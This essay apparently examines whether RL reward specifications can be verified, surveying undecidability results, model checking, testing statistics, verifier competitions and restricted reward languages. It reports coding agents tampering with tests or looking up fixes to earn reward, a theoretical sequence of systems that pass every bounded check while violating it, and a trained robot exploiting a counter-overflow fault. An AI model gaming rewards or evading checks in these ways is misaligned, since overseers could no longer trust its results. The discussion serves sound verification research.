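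The first is computational. Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Deciding whether such a network has a given property is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. For networks that can simulate any program, the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Both results are about whole classes of networks. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models don't strictly belong to the second class, because they have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, so the NP-hardness result is the one that applies to them. The same is true of a reward model, a neural network trained to output rewards, if it has the same limits. Checking such a model may still take far too long, but not because the problem is undecidable.

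Agarwal's second reason is that a finite set of tests can't always distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one. Suppose a classifier reads a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values. A checker that tries no input in that range must give both the same verdict, so it either approves the misaligned one, which makes it unsound, or rejects the aligned one, which makes it incomplete. More tests narrow the range of thresholds the checker can't tell apart, but no finite number of tests eliminates it.

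This argument assumes that the checker learns about the system only from its outputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the checker the system itself, and a checker that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. The argument therefore applies to testing but not to proof. A written reward specification can be inspected, and for the three-tool machine, a search through nine states settled a question about an unlimited number of traces. Similarly, the method in Agarwal's experiment passes whole ranges of inputs through a small network at once. It certified a safety property on up to 49% of the intended region, which contains infinitely many inputs, but was inconclusive on the largest parts of the region.

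Agarwal also shows that any two of the three properties can hold together. Exhaustive solvers are sound and complete but can be very slow. A checker that covers only a bounded set of inputs can be sound and fast.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, collects further hardness results. One shows that verifying even simple properties of a simplified kind of transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes exponential memory in the worst case. Großmann accepts that worst-case results do not make every restricted system or property hard to check, but defends using them because a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases too, and because even a tiny failure rate produces many failures when a system is used millions of times.

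That standard is fair for anyone who promises a procedure to certify every reward. It is less of a problem for someone with a proof about one reward, because the proof already covers that reward's rare cases.

### The appeal to finite hardware

Real computers have finite memory, so every question about what one will do is decidable in principle. Some researchers also propose building AI systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita responds with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It states that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, and an example of a first-order sentence is "every tool has a hook".

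The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete halting run of M as a grid, with time along one side and memory cells along the other. If M halts, the grid is finite, so some finite structure makes the sentence true. If M never halts, no finite structure does. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever, and no algorithm can confirm this for every program that runs forever.

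We can build the same situation with rewards. Suppose a reward specification runs a two-counter program P and gives a forbidden reward if P halts. If we cap both counters at a fixed K, and the specification fails with no reward when a counter would exceed K, it is an ordinary reward machine with finitely many states, which an algorithm can check. But the specification is safe for every K only if P never halts, so no algorithm can confirm safety for every K in all cases where it holds.

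Gumbau Mezquita grants that a single fixed finite structure is decidable by exhaustive search, although the search can be infeasible in practice, as with the roughly 10^44 positions of chess. The theorem is about all finite structures, so applying it to a particular machine requires a further premise. Gumbau Mezquita's premise is that a general AI will keep rewriting itself, so a useful guarantee has to cover whatever configuration it turns into next.

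Nothing like that premise holds for a tool room with one three-tool cabinet. A manufacturer who ships one specification for all cabinets does face a question about every cabinet size K, but the theorem only rules out an algorithm that answers such questions for every specification. The one-counter tool reward has a short proof that works for every K. As long as the robot has broken no rule, the counter equals the number of tools taken minus those returned, and the robot receives reward only when the counter is at zero.

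Gumbau Mezquita also proves a theorem about systems that change. Suppose a fixed, computable procedure turns each program into its successor and turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some further technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next step preserves safety".

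Gumbau Mezquita draws a stronger conclusion, that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate. A procedure that doubles every reward value is a counterexample. It changes the reward function each time, but a function that assigns zero to kept tools will still assign zero. Gumbau Mezquita does accept that limiting a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but says the system then loses capacity for self-improvement.

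### Checks that a bad system can pass for ever

If exact certification is impossible, designers may settle for repeated checks of limited size. Suppose that at each stage, a checker tests a system on some finite set of inputs and approves it if it behaves correctly on all of them. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any such checker, there is a sequence of systems that it approves at every stage, although every one of them violates the property. Each system behaves correctly on the inputs that the checker will test at that stage, and wrongly on all the others.

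Suppose inspectors score every trace of up to ten events in the first month, up to eleven in the second, and so on. A reward revised every month could pass every inspection by being correct up to the current limit, even if it credited robots for keeping tools on all longer traces.

The theorem shows that for every checker of this kind, some bad sequence exists. It doesn't show that any given system is on such a sequence, and Gumbau Mezquita calls that an empirical question. The construction also requires that the builder know in advance which inputs the checker will examine, and that the checker look only at behaviour. An inspector who reads the code would see that rewards depend on the length of the trace. One who draws traces at random after the reward is fixed has at least some chance of finding a bad one.

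### Rewards that models write and revise

The most practical argument that undecidability rules out certifying a reward is that people now write fewer rewards by hand. Someone who writes a reward by hand can choose a form that is easy to prove things about.

*R^2E* (2026) traces the change to a system called Eureka, in which a language model writes a reward, an agent trains on it, and the model reads the results and writes a better one, with no human in the loop. *EvoNav* (2026) does this for robot navigation, using rewards written as Python functions that the model adjusts after rounds of training. One of the prompts in *RF-Agent* (2026) gives the model an old reward and its training results and tells it to write a new one with a different form and a higher task score. The prompt encourages novel ideas and adding or removing components, but it doesn't require a reward that anyone could verify.

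Python can express any computation, so in principle these rewards belong to the class that Rice's theorem covers, though many of them are probably simple. The starting template in *EvoNav* has a bonus for success, a penalty for collision and a term for the distance to the goal, and an engineer could analyse that by hand. But the designers lose any assurance that the next version will be as simple.

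They may also lose their earlier proofs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, observe that existing methods generate and revise each reward as one monolithic program, which makes it hard to keep the parts that worked. It is similarly hard to carry a proof about the old program over to the new one. Their method keeps a pool of tested modules and builds each reward as a weighted sum of them. They do this to improve training, but it would also help with proofs, because if every module gives no reward to a robot that has kept a tool, then neither does any weighted sum.

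Coding agents make rewards that run arbitrary programs much more realistic. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, describes rewards that run a suite of tests on whatever code the agent submits, much as the tool reward runs a program spelled out by the robot's opening events. The tests cover only finitely many cases, and whether the code does the right thing on every input is the kind of question that no algorithm can answer in general. The paper cites Rice's theorem in a footnote as independent support for its claim that a perfect verifier is unrealistic. The paper's main reasons for that claim are that people leave their intentions underspecified and that training pushes agents to exploit any gap between the reward and the intention.

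These rewards also keep changing. When a test script fails validation, another agent repairs it. When stronger coding agents learned to look up the original fix or tamper with the tests, the Qwen Team added a judge of task quality and a monitor of the agent's behaviour. The share of tasks that agents solved by such shortcuts then fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as agents become more capable, and that the verifier has to develop along with them.

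If that is right, a certificate for one version of a reward no longer applies once somebody revises the reward. Designers then need either a new proof after every revision or a way to check beforehand whether a revision will preserve the certified property. If revisions can be arbitrary code, no algorithm can do this check correctly in every case.

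## The case that undecidability hardly matters in practice

Designers who deploy a reward need a proof only about the reward they wrote, not an algorithm that can check every possible reward, and they can write that reward so that a proof is easy to find. If this is right, the theorems about whole classes of programs are true but seldom cause problems in practice.

### A proof about one program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) supports this argument with a comparison from mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, no procedure can predict what every program will do, but anyone can predict what a program will do if it prints one line and stops. According to CSER, it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, and AI engineers almost never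 need to ask whether their programs will halt.

Someone could deliberately build a calculator that, before adding *a* and *b*, runs some program *T* for *a* steps and gives an answer 1 too low if *T* has halted by then. The calculator adds correctly for all inputs exactly when *T* never halts, so no algorithm can determine, for every calculator of this kind, whether it always adds correctly. But nobody who wanted a calculator would build one this way. The hybrid reward, which hides a two-counter program behind the event "drop", is just as unnatural.

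Engineers also usually have a reason to expect a program to work when they write it, and a proof is that reason written out. For the tool reward, the reason is that the counter always equals the number of tools still out, which is the core of its proof. If a later version becomes too complicated to prove anything about, the designers can simplify it. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is therefore still useful, because they can respond to that answer by rewriting the reward.

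This helps much less with programs that nobody designed to be provable. Training sets the parameters of a reward model, so no designer chose them for a reason that could be written down. The same is true of a long reward program that a language model has revised many times to get a better score.

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligent machine could run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Designers of rewards for coding agents can't avoid arbitrary programs this way, because the reward function has to run whatever code the agent submits. They can stop any code that is still running after a fixed time and count it as a failure. The reward function then always returns a value, but code that passes the tests may still be wrong.

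CSER also accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and have unintended consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. So its reply removes a theoretical obstacle, but designers still have to check their programs.

### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking exhaustively searches for violations up to a fixed number of steps, k. Suppose the designers want to check that the one-counter tool reward never gives reward to a robot that has kept a tool. For the check, they add a variable d, the number of tools taken minus the number returned. The reward itself doesn't use d.

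Let x stand for the control state, the counter c and the number d together, and let e stand for an event. The designers "unroll" the reward by writing one copy of its rules for each step:

Start(x₀) ∧ Step(x₀, e₁, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(xₖ₋₁, eₖ, xₖ) ∧ (Bad(x₁) ∨ … ∨ Bad(xₖ))

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". "Start" requires the control state to be "taking" and both numbers to be zero, "Step" encodes the rows of the reward's table, and "Bad" is true if the robot has received the reward while d is above zero. The designers give this formula to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds some, the values of e₁ to eₖ give a trace that breaks the rule. If it proves there are none, no trace of up to k steps breaks the rule.

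If each step has one of three kinds of event or none, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, traces of 100 steps. A solver rules out huge groups of these traces at once by deriving consequences of the formula, although in some cases it can still take far too long.

The method finds nothing wrong with the correct reward for any k. But suppose a programmer stores the counter in 8 bits, so that it goes back to 0 after 255. A robot takes 257 tools, which leaves the counter at 1. It then returns one tool and shuts the cabinet. The counter is now at 0, so the robot gets a reward of 1 while keeping 256 tools. This trace has 259 events, and no shorter trace reveals the fault, so a search with k = 258 reports no violation and k must be raised to 259 to find it.

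The same solver can sometimes prove by induction that a rule holds for traces of every length. The designers propose the statement "c equals d in both working states". They then use the solver to check whether the statement holds at the start, and whether any single step leads from a state where it holds to a working state where it fails. For the correct reward, no such step exists, because each "take" adds 1 to both numbers and each "return" subtracts 1 from both. Since the automaton gives reward only when c is zero, the rule follows.

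For the 8-bit version, the solver immediately finds a step that breaks the statement. If c and d are both 255 and the robot takes another tool, c becomes 0 and d becomes 256. The bounded search needed 259 steps to reach this fault, which induction finds in one.

The hard part of induction is finding the right statement. A true statement can fail the one-step question because of a state the robot can never reach, and the designers then have to strengthen the statement. Some tools automate part of this with k-induction, which assumes that the statement held for the last k steps instead of just one. No tool can find a suitable statement for every correct two-counter reward, since that would mean confirming compliance in every case.

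### Abstraction

An abstraction replaces a system with a simpler one that includes all its behaviours. For the tool reward, we can forget the exact count and record only whether it is zero, some (at least one) or unknown (zero or more). This leaves three working states, along with success and failure:

| Abstract state | After "take" | After "return" | After "shut" |
|---|---|---|---|
| taking, zero | taking, some | failure | failure |
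| taking, some | taking, some | returning, unknown | failure |
| returning, unknown | failure | returning, unknown; or failure | success or failure |

Where the table gives two outcomes, the abstract machine allows both. For example, subtracting 1 from "some" gives "unknown" because the robot may have returned its last tool or may have more to return.

Every trace that earns a reward from the real automaton can also earn one from the abstract automaton. So if a particular route to success is impossible in the abstract automaton, it is also impossible in the real one. The table shows that the robot has to take at least one tool and return at least one before it can succeed. A search through five states proves this for traces of every length and cabinets of every size.

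The abstraction is too coarse to prove that the robot returns everything. Suppose the robot takes two tools, returns one and shuts the cabinet. The abstract machine is then in the state "returning, unknown", which allows success, so the checker raises an alarm. The alarm is false because the real counter is at 1 and the robot gets no reward. The method is sound, but it is not complete because it can raise false alarms like this one.

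A checker can replay the alarm on the real automaton and, if the alarm is false, refine the abstraction. It might split "some" into "one" and "more than one". That removes the alarm, but a new one appears for a robot that takes three tools and returns two. If the checker then adds a separate category for "two", another false alarm appears for a robot that takes four tools, and so on forever. Tracking the statement "c equals d" would remove all these alarms at once, so success depends on which refinement the checker chooses.

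The proof also depends on the abstraction including every behaviour of the program. In the table, taking another tool always leads from "some" to "some", but the 8-bit counter can go from 255 to 0. If designers use this table for the 8-bit program, their proof is about a different reward from the one they are running.

### Testing

For testing, designers need only run the reward on sample traces and see whether it pays a robot that has kept a tool. Suppose they draw traces independently at random, and the reward is wrong on a fraction p of them. The probability that n traces in a row are all clean is

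(1 − p)ⁿ

The designers want to be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000. If p were 1 in 10,000 or more, the probability of n clean traces would be at most 0.9999ⁿ. This bound falls to 5% when n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 29,956, so they need roughly 30,000 clean traces. For a limit of 1 in a million, they need roughly 3 million.

This method works for any reward that returns an amount for each trace, including two-counter rewards and neural networks. It needs neither a proof nor access to the code. But the confidence applies only to the distribution the designers drew the traces from.

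Suppose they chose "take", "return" or "shut" with equal probability at each step. Fewer than one in 10¹²⁰ of their traces would begin with 257 takes, so they would never see the 8-bit fault, and their estimate of p would be accurate. Now suppose a robot needs 257 tools for a job, so all its traces begin with 257 takes. If it tries shutting the cabinet after returning one tool during training, it will discover that this already earns the reward. Because of the discount factor, a reward that arrives 256 steps earlier is worth more, so training pushes the robot towards the fault. After training, p might be close to 1.

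Testers can do better than random sampling by looking for inputs that are likely to cause errors. Test-Comp (2026), a competition for programs that generate tests, included 1,895 tasks that required a test exposing an error. The best program, FuSeBMC, scored 1,486 points, about 78% of the maximum, and the runner-up scored 1,151, about 61%. Good tools therefore find most of these errors, but not all.

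### How well tools do on undecidable problems

Whether a two-counter reward is obtainable is the same kind of question for a designer as whether a program halts, which existing tools try to prove.

Tools usually prove that a loop ends by finding a ranking function, a whole number that goes down on each pass and can't drop below zero. In the example program that adds 1 to A twice and then repeatedly subtracts 1, A is a ranking function for the loop. In the variant that never halts, A keeps alternating between 2 and 1, and a tool can prove that the program runs forever by finding a repeated state. The program that searches for an odd perfect number is much harder to analyze. If no such number exists, the program runs forever without repeating a state, and nobody knows how to prove that it runs forever.

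Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko showed in 2006 that termination proofs were practical for real systems code. Their tool, Terminator, automatically proved termination for Windows device drivers. It could combine several ranking functions instead of needing one for the whole program, as long as every stretch of execution that starts and ends at the same point in the program lowers at least one of them.

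The annual Competition on Software Verification shows what current verification tools can do. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report on 74 tools, many of which combine bounded model checking, induction and abstraction. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. For many tasks, it also had to supply evidence for its answer, and a second program had to confirm that evidence. The table shows the results for C programs. Its last column covers the tasks not included in the other columns.

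| Question | Tool | Tasks | Solved | Right but unconfirmed | Wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program always halt? | PROTON | 2,146 | 1,780 | 162 | 1 | 203 |
| Does the program always halt? | UAutomizer | 2,146 | 1,558 | 5 | 0 | 583 |
| Does the program always halt? | AProVE | 2,146 | 1,011 | 42 | 0 | 1,093 |
| Can the program call a forbidden function? | CPAchecker | 14,375 | 8,053 | 365 | 2 | 5,955 |
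| Several questions about systems software | Mopsa | 4,394 | 1,920 | 28 | 0 | 2,446 |
| All questions together | UAutomizer | 36,402 | 16,550 | 736 | 10 | 19,106 |

PROTON, the best termination tool, gave the right answer for about 90% of the programs and a wrong one for a single program. The error was a false alarm, so PROTON never wrongly reported that a program always halts. On the other questions, the winning tools gave no usable answer about half the time but made very few mistakes.

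The scoring encourages this pattern. A correct proof earns 2 points, a wrong proof loses 32, a false alarm loses 16, and giving no answer scores 0. A tool should therefore claim a proof only if the proof is at least 94% likely to be correct. In the detailed scores from SV-COMP (2026), the competition's results page, a tool called Infer scored −131,447 out of a possible 23,331 on the question about forbidden functions. The low error rates in the table are for the winners, and designers can't assume that every verification tool will match them.

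Results also vary widely between types of program. UAutomizer scored 201 of 257 points on whether Linux device drivers halt, while PROTON scored 37. On programs that use a particular C library for data tables, PROTON scored 54 of 64 and UAutomizer scored 0. Designers who run several tools will therefore get more answers than any one tool gives. But all the tools did poorly on 836 tasks about an Intel security module, where the best score was 71 out of 1,014.

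The competition is a somewhat generous test for two reasons. First, Beyer and Strejček explain that the tasks are public and that teams can run their tools on them, fix errors and resubmit before the final evaluation. Second, a C program on a real machine has finite memory, so questions about its behavior are decidable in principle.

The Termination Competition includes programs whose integers have no size limit, for which the halting problem is strictly undecidable. Frohn (2026) reports in *termCOMP ’26* that T2, a successor to Terminator, won this category. The top four tools finished within 25 points of one another, and the entrants produced five new proofs. The tools VeryMax and KoAT contradicted each other, and the organisers could not work out which was right. So these tools do make mistakes, and an answer is more trustworthy if it comes with a proof that another program can check.

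### Proofs written by AI

A proof checker is a program that checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. It can be much smaller than the program that found the proof, and it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Designers can therefore use proofs written by an AI system they don't trust. If the system submits a proof that the counter in the 8-bit reward always equals the number of tools still out, the checker rejects it at the step where the counter wraps from 255 to 0.

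AI systems now write such proofs, and they have entered the contests in which people prove programs correct. VerifyThis' *Latest Awards* lists an entry called NaginAI as the 2026 winner of a prize for the most impressive use of AI. Most of the effort in producing a certificate has been the skilled work of finding the right statements and filling in the steps. If that work becomes easy, designers can ask for a certificate for each reward and a new one after each revision. That would partly answer the worry that a proof about one version of a reward doesn't carry over to the next.

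An AI system can also predict whether a program halts. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that do this. A prediction may help designers decide where to look, but it isn't a proof. Even if a model is right 99% of the time, the designers still don't know whether it is wrong about the reward they are checking.

More capable AI can make unanswered cases rarer among the rewards that people use. It will not provide a decision procedure, because an AI system running on a computer is an algorithm and the halting theorem applies to it.

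### Training on a logic that no algorithm can decide

Reinforcement learning researchers already use specifications from languages that have undecidable problems. One such language is HyperLTL, a logic for hyperproperties, which compare several traces at once. *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL\* Is Even Harder* (Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "any two traces with the same inputs also have the same outputs", which can't be checked on a single trace the way an ordinary rule such as "no drops" can. A rule of the same form could require that any two robots in a tool room that take and return tools in the same order get the same reward.

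A HyperLTL formula is satisfiable if some set of traces makes it true. Designers would like to check this, because an unsatisfiable formula is a contradictory specification. Fortin and colleagues prove that satisfiability is much harder for HyperLTL than the halting problem. It isn't even semi-decidable. Satisfiability is decidable for formulas of the form "there exist traces such that, for all traces, ...", but already undecidable for formulas of the form "for every trace there is another such that ...".

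*HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents on formulas with this undecidable order. In one example, a firefighter and a medic move around a grid. The firefighter has to put out all the fires and the medic has to reach all the victims. They must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic can't enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. The formula requires that for every path of the firefighter, there is a path of the medic that meets these conditions.

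The system runs the agents for a limited number of steps and computes how well those traces satisfy the formula, without ever checking whether the formula is satisfiable. For "the distance is always below 3", it subtracts the distance from 3 at each step and takes the smallest result. Distances of 1, 2 and 1 give 2, 1 and 2, so the score is 1. If the distance ever reaches 4, the score is at most −1. For "eventually", the system takes the largest result instead. The agents then receive the combined score as their reward and learn with standard algorithms.

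The method works because computing the score of given traces is a finite calculation, while satisfiability is a question about all possible sets of traces. The limit on the number of steps does not by itself avoid undecidability, since Fortin and colleagues prove that satisfiability is just as hard for finite traces.

On a 3-by-3 grid, the medic completed the rescue in about 144 steps on average, compared with 787 for agents trained by the same algorithm with a hand-written reward. Hsu and colleagues also use the Post Correspondence Problem, which is undecidable. Given a set of dominoes with symbols on their top and bottom halves, the problem is to decide whether someone can lay them in a row, using each kind as often as necessary, so that the top and bottom read the same. No algorithm can do this for every set of dominoes, but agents can still practise extending partial matches for a particular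 set.

Good training results don't guarantee that the agents follow the formula. In another experiment, two agents had to reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions:

| Map | Steps with HypRL | Collisions with HypRL | Steps with shield | Collisions with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 7.58 | 0.25 | 17.4 | 0 |
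| Pentagon | 11.90 | 0.53 | 75.2 | 0 |
| SUNY | 12.48 | 0 | 11.50 | 0 |
| MIT | 23.20 | 0 | 33.46 | 0 |

The agents trained on the formula were faster on three of the four maps, but they still collided on two of them, even though the formula forbids collisions. They had not learned to avoid collisions every time. Undecidability wasn't the cause, since the system could compute the score of every trace it received. Designers who need a guarantee have to add something like the shield.

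### Problems that people choose and programs that optimisers produce

People chose the competition problems. Termination Portal's *Termination Competition* describes a database of submitted problems that is open to non-participants, and anyone can contribute to the collection used in the software verification competition. Many of the programs in that collection, such as device drivers, come from engineers who wanted them to work. Tools could do well on these programs and badly on ones produced by optimisation.

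A proof that no trace earns a forbidden reward still holds when an agent optimises its behaviour under a fixed reward, because the proof covers every trace, including those that only a very capable agent would find. Bounded model checking gives the same guarantee for traces within its bound. Only testing becomes less reliable, because the agent changes which traces are common.

The situation is different when an optimiser writes the reward, as in systems where a language model revises reward code to improve a task score. This search doesn't select for anything like the hybrid reward, since hiding a hard problem in the code doesn't raise the score, but it doesn't select for code that is easy to prove things about either. Designers should therefore expect more "don't know" answers than the competition results suggest. With a sound checker, these answers would lead them to reject more good rewards,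 but not to approve bad ones. Designers could also require a proof before accepting a reward, so that the search favours code the tools can handle.

That condition creates a new risk if the checker has faults. UAutomizer gave three wrong proofs in the competition, on programs that nobody had selected to fool it. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one bad reward in 5,000, and a search tries 50,000 bad rewards. The checker will approve about ten, and the search will keep any that also have high task scores. A second, independent checker reduces this risk but may have faults of its own. In Beyer and Strejček's competition for programs that confirm other tools' proofs, UAutomizer handled 74,061 pieces of evidence correctly and wrongly confirmed 11. Another tool, Goblint, handled 52,863 and made no errors.

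In 2026, a researcher submitted 30 new problems, chosen to be difficult, to the Termination Competition as examples that run forever without looping. Frohn reports that the tools found certified answers for five and uncertified proofs for two more, while one tool gave a faulty proof that a problem terminates. Most of the rest went unsolved. The problems concern rules for rewriting symbols, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for C programs, but seven out of 30 is far below PROTON's 90%. Of the five problems with certified answers, one terminated and four had loops, contrary to their descriptions, which shows that even an expert can find it hard to judge by eye what a small program will do.

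The software verification competition has no category for reward programs. A hand-written reward like the one for the tools is far smaller than a device driver, so verifiers may do better on it than on the competition's systems software. For rewards that a language model has revised many times, designers can run several verifiers and count how often they return no answer.

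## The case for writing rewards in a restricted language

Designers can avoid many unanswered questions by restricting the language before anyone writes a reward in it. They can choose the weakest language that expresses the task, so that general algorithms can check every reward written in it, including those a language model writes. For tool return, one counter or stack is enough for cabinets of every size, so designers don't need the second counter that makes basic questions undecidable.

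### One stack, and how much of it the agent sees

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* adds one stack to a reward machine. The machine's state, the current event and the top symbol on the stack together determine the next state, the reward and the symbols that replace the top one.

In its maze task, an agent has to find a treasure and then leave by exactly the path it took in, reversed. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack. On the way out, each move has to be the opposite of the top symbol, which the machine then removes. Suppose the treasure is two squares up and one to the right:

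| Move | Stack after the move, top first |
|---|---|
| up | up |
| up | up, up |
| right (reaches the treasure) | right, up, up |
| left | up, up |
| down | up |
| down (reaches the exit) | empty |

The agent has completed the task when it reaches the exit with an empty stack.

To choose its moves, the agent may need to see the stack as well as the machine's state, and the stack can take many forms. If there are g different symbols and the stack holds at most n of them, the number of possible stacks is

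1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ

With two symbols, 20 steps and at most one symbol added per step, there are 2²¹ − 1, or 2,097,151, possible stacks. A table of what to do would need an entry for each stack at every position in the environment. But if the agent sees only the top symbol, there are three cases: an empty stack, the first symbol or the second. In the maze, which has four symbols, the same 20 steps allow about 1.5 trillion stacks, compared with five cases for an agent that sees only the top symbol.

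The tool reward needs only one symbol, so 21 stacks are possible in 20 steps. An agent that sees only the top of the stack can tell whether any tools are still out, which is enough to choose between returning another tool and shutting the cabinet.

Hiding the rest of the stack can lower an agent's reward on other tasks. In one experiment, the stack held one to five paint stains and the agent had to request the right amount of soap. Agents that could see more symbols did better, and only the agent that could see all five always requested the right amount.

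The paper gives a test for whether seeing the top k symbols is enough. It computes the optimal policy for an agent that sees the whole stack, up to some maximum height, and then compares all situations that differ only below the top k symbols. If they have the same value and the same best actions, the agent loses nothing by seeing only k symbols. However, the test requires solving the large problem that designers wanted to avoid. It is also stricter than necessary. For example, two agents in the maze may have the same top symbol but different distances left to walk, so their discounted values differ even though the same move is best for both.

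Agents trained on mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. The agent that saw only the top symbol of its stack learned all three, while the one that saw the whole stack learned only the smallest. Agents with counters did no better than the whole-stack agent. They had to store the path as a number in base 4, and updating that number took so many additions that training episodes probably ran out of time. On a task that only required counting, one of the counter agents did as well as the best stack agent.

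These results are about how fast agents learn, which depends mainly on how much of the stack they see. Designers can check the reward only if the machine has a single stack, regardless of how much of it the agent sees.

### A temporal logic without lookahead

Robots often have to meet conditions on positions, weights or speeds. In *Do It for HER*, Olivieri, Lasca and colleagues (2026) write such conditions directly into the reward using a temporal logic, so designers don't have to program a labelling function to turn them into events. A formula in this logic combines conditions on numbers and other data with operators such as F ("at some point from now on") and X ("at the next step"). The conditions belong to a background theory, such as the arithmetic of real numbers.

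The full logic also has a lookahead operator, which refers to a variable's value at the next step. With it, a formula can express "the next value of c is c + 1", which is enough to describe a halting run of a two-counter program, using one variable for the current instruction and two for the counters. No algorithm can therefore decide whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable, even if the background theory is whole numbers with addition, which is decidable on its own. Satisfiability is still semi-decidable if the theory is decidable.

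Olivieri and colleagues remove the lookahead operator, so that each condition concerns the values at a single step. One of their tasks requires a car to reach a checkpoint and then a goal:

F( (x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03² ∧ X F( (x − 0.2)² + (y − 0.08)² < 0.03² ) )

The first inequality is true when the car is within 0.03 of the checkpoint, and the second when it is within 0.03 of the goal. Replacing them with the letters A and B gives

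F( A ∧ X F B )

Standard software turns this into a finite automaton with three states. At each step, a solver works out which letters are true, and the automaton moves accordingly:

| Car's position | True letters | Automaton's state after the step |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | checkpoint not reached |
| (−0.21, −0.07) | A | checkpoint reached |
| (0, 0) | none | checkpoint reached |
| (0.19, 0.09) | B | finished |

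The solver takes the place of a hand-written labelling function, and the result is an ordinary reward machine.

To check the reward over all traces, designers also need to know which letters can be true together. The formula F(x < 1 ∧ x > 2) becomes F(A ∧ B), which looks satisfiable, but no number is both below 1 and above 2. There are finitely many combinations of letters, so the solver can rule out the impossible ones, and a search through the automaton can then determine whether any trace built from the remaining combinations satisfies the formula. The fragment is therefore as decidable as its background theory. Real arithmetic is decidable even with multiplication, but whole-number arithmetic with multiplication is not, so removing lookahead doesn't make the fragment decidable in that case.

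Without lookahead, a formula can no longer require the speed to change by at most 1 between steps. Designers could have the environment report the previous speed as a separate variable, but a checker that treats the two speeds as unrelated will also consider traces in which the reported previous speed is wrong. As with other abstractions, the checker will never approve a bad reward but may raise false alarms.

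The fragment also can't count "take" and "return" events, because every formula becomes a finite automaton. If the robot's software reports n, the number of tools out, designers can write

F( n ≥ 1 ∧ X F( shut ∧ n = 0 ) )

This formula requires the robot to take something and later shut the cabinet with nothing out, whatever the cabinet's size. But the software that reports n now does the counting, and a proof about the formula doesn't cover that software.

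Olivieri and colleagues argue that lookahead is neither natural nor useful for specifying rewards. Their experiments are consistent with this, but every task involves moving a car or a robot arm to given positions, which never requires comparing one step with the next.

They also used the automaton to speed up learning. The agent runs the automaton itself, so it can copy each real step, change the automaton's state in the copy, and compute the reward it would have earned. A second technique treats the place where a failed attempt ended as the goal. In the hardest parking task, the car had to visit two checkpoints in either order and then park at the correct angle. Only agents that used both techniques learned to do this. With the robot arm, no method was best on every task.

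### Rewards with subroutines

A restricted reward language helps with questions about the reward itself, but how much reward an agent can get also depends on the environment. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) studies systems made of subroutines that can call one another or themselves. Each subroutine is a small Markov decision process with entry and exit points, and a stack stores the unfinished calls.

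Such a system can include a reward. In one example, a robot has to reach a target without running out of battery. Each unit of charging calls a subroutine and each unit of use returns from one, so the height of the stack is the battery level. An ordinary reward machine can't track the battery level if it has no limit.

Hahn and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether some policy's expected reward exceeds a given threshold, even if every policy finishes in a finite number of steps on average. One stack is therefore enough to make questions about achievable reward undecidable when chance is involved, although the basic questions about a one-stack reward specification are decidable.

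They also prove that the best achievable reward is PAC-learnable, meaning that an algorithm can estimate it as closely as desired, with high probability, from an amount of data bounded in advance. The proof assumes that the total reward has a known bound, that the stack shrinks on average as the system runs, and that small errors in the estimated probabilities cannot make the system run indefinitely. A discount factor can replace these assumptions.

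These two results are compatible. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the estimate is 10.003, with a possible error of 0.01. The true optimum could be exactly 10 or slightly more. More data shrinks the error, but if the optimum is exactly 10, no amount of data can rule out that it is slightly more. Designers who only need a good policy will rarely care about that difference.

The general guarantee doesn't promise a fast algorithm. Hahn and colleagues prove efficient learning only for systems in which every subroutine has a single exit. They give the example of a computing job that costs 8 to run in one piece, or 1 to split into three parts and combine again, plus the cost of the parts. A fast server charges 1 per part but crashes with probability 0.4, and then the part has to be redone. If C is the expected cost of always using it, then

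C = 1 + 0.4C

so C is about 1.67. A reliable server costs about 1.45 per part on average, including interruptions. The best plan is to split the job and use the reliable server, for a total of about 5.34.

A single equation is enough for C because what follows a part is the same no matter how the part was completed. If a subroutine has several exits, the best choice inside it depends on the value of each exit to the caller, and that value can depend on the whole stack.

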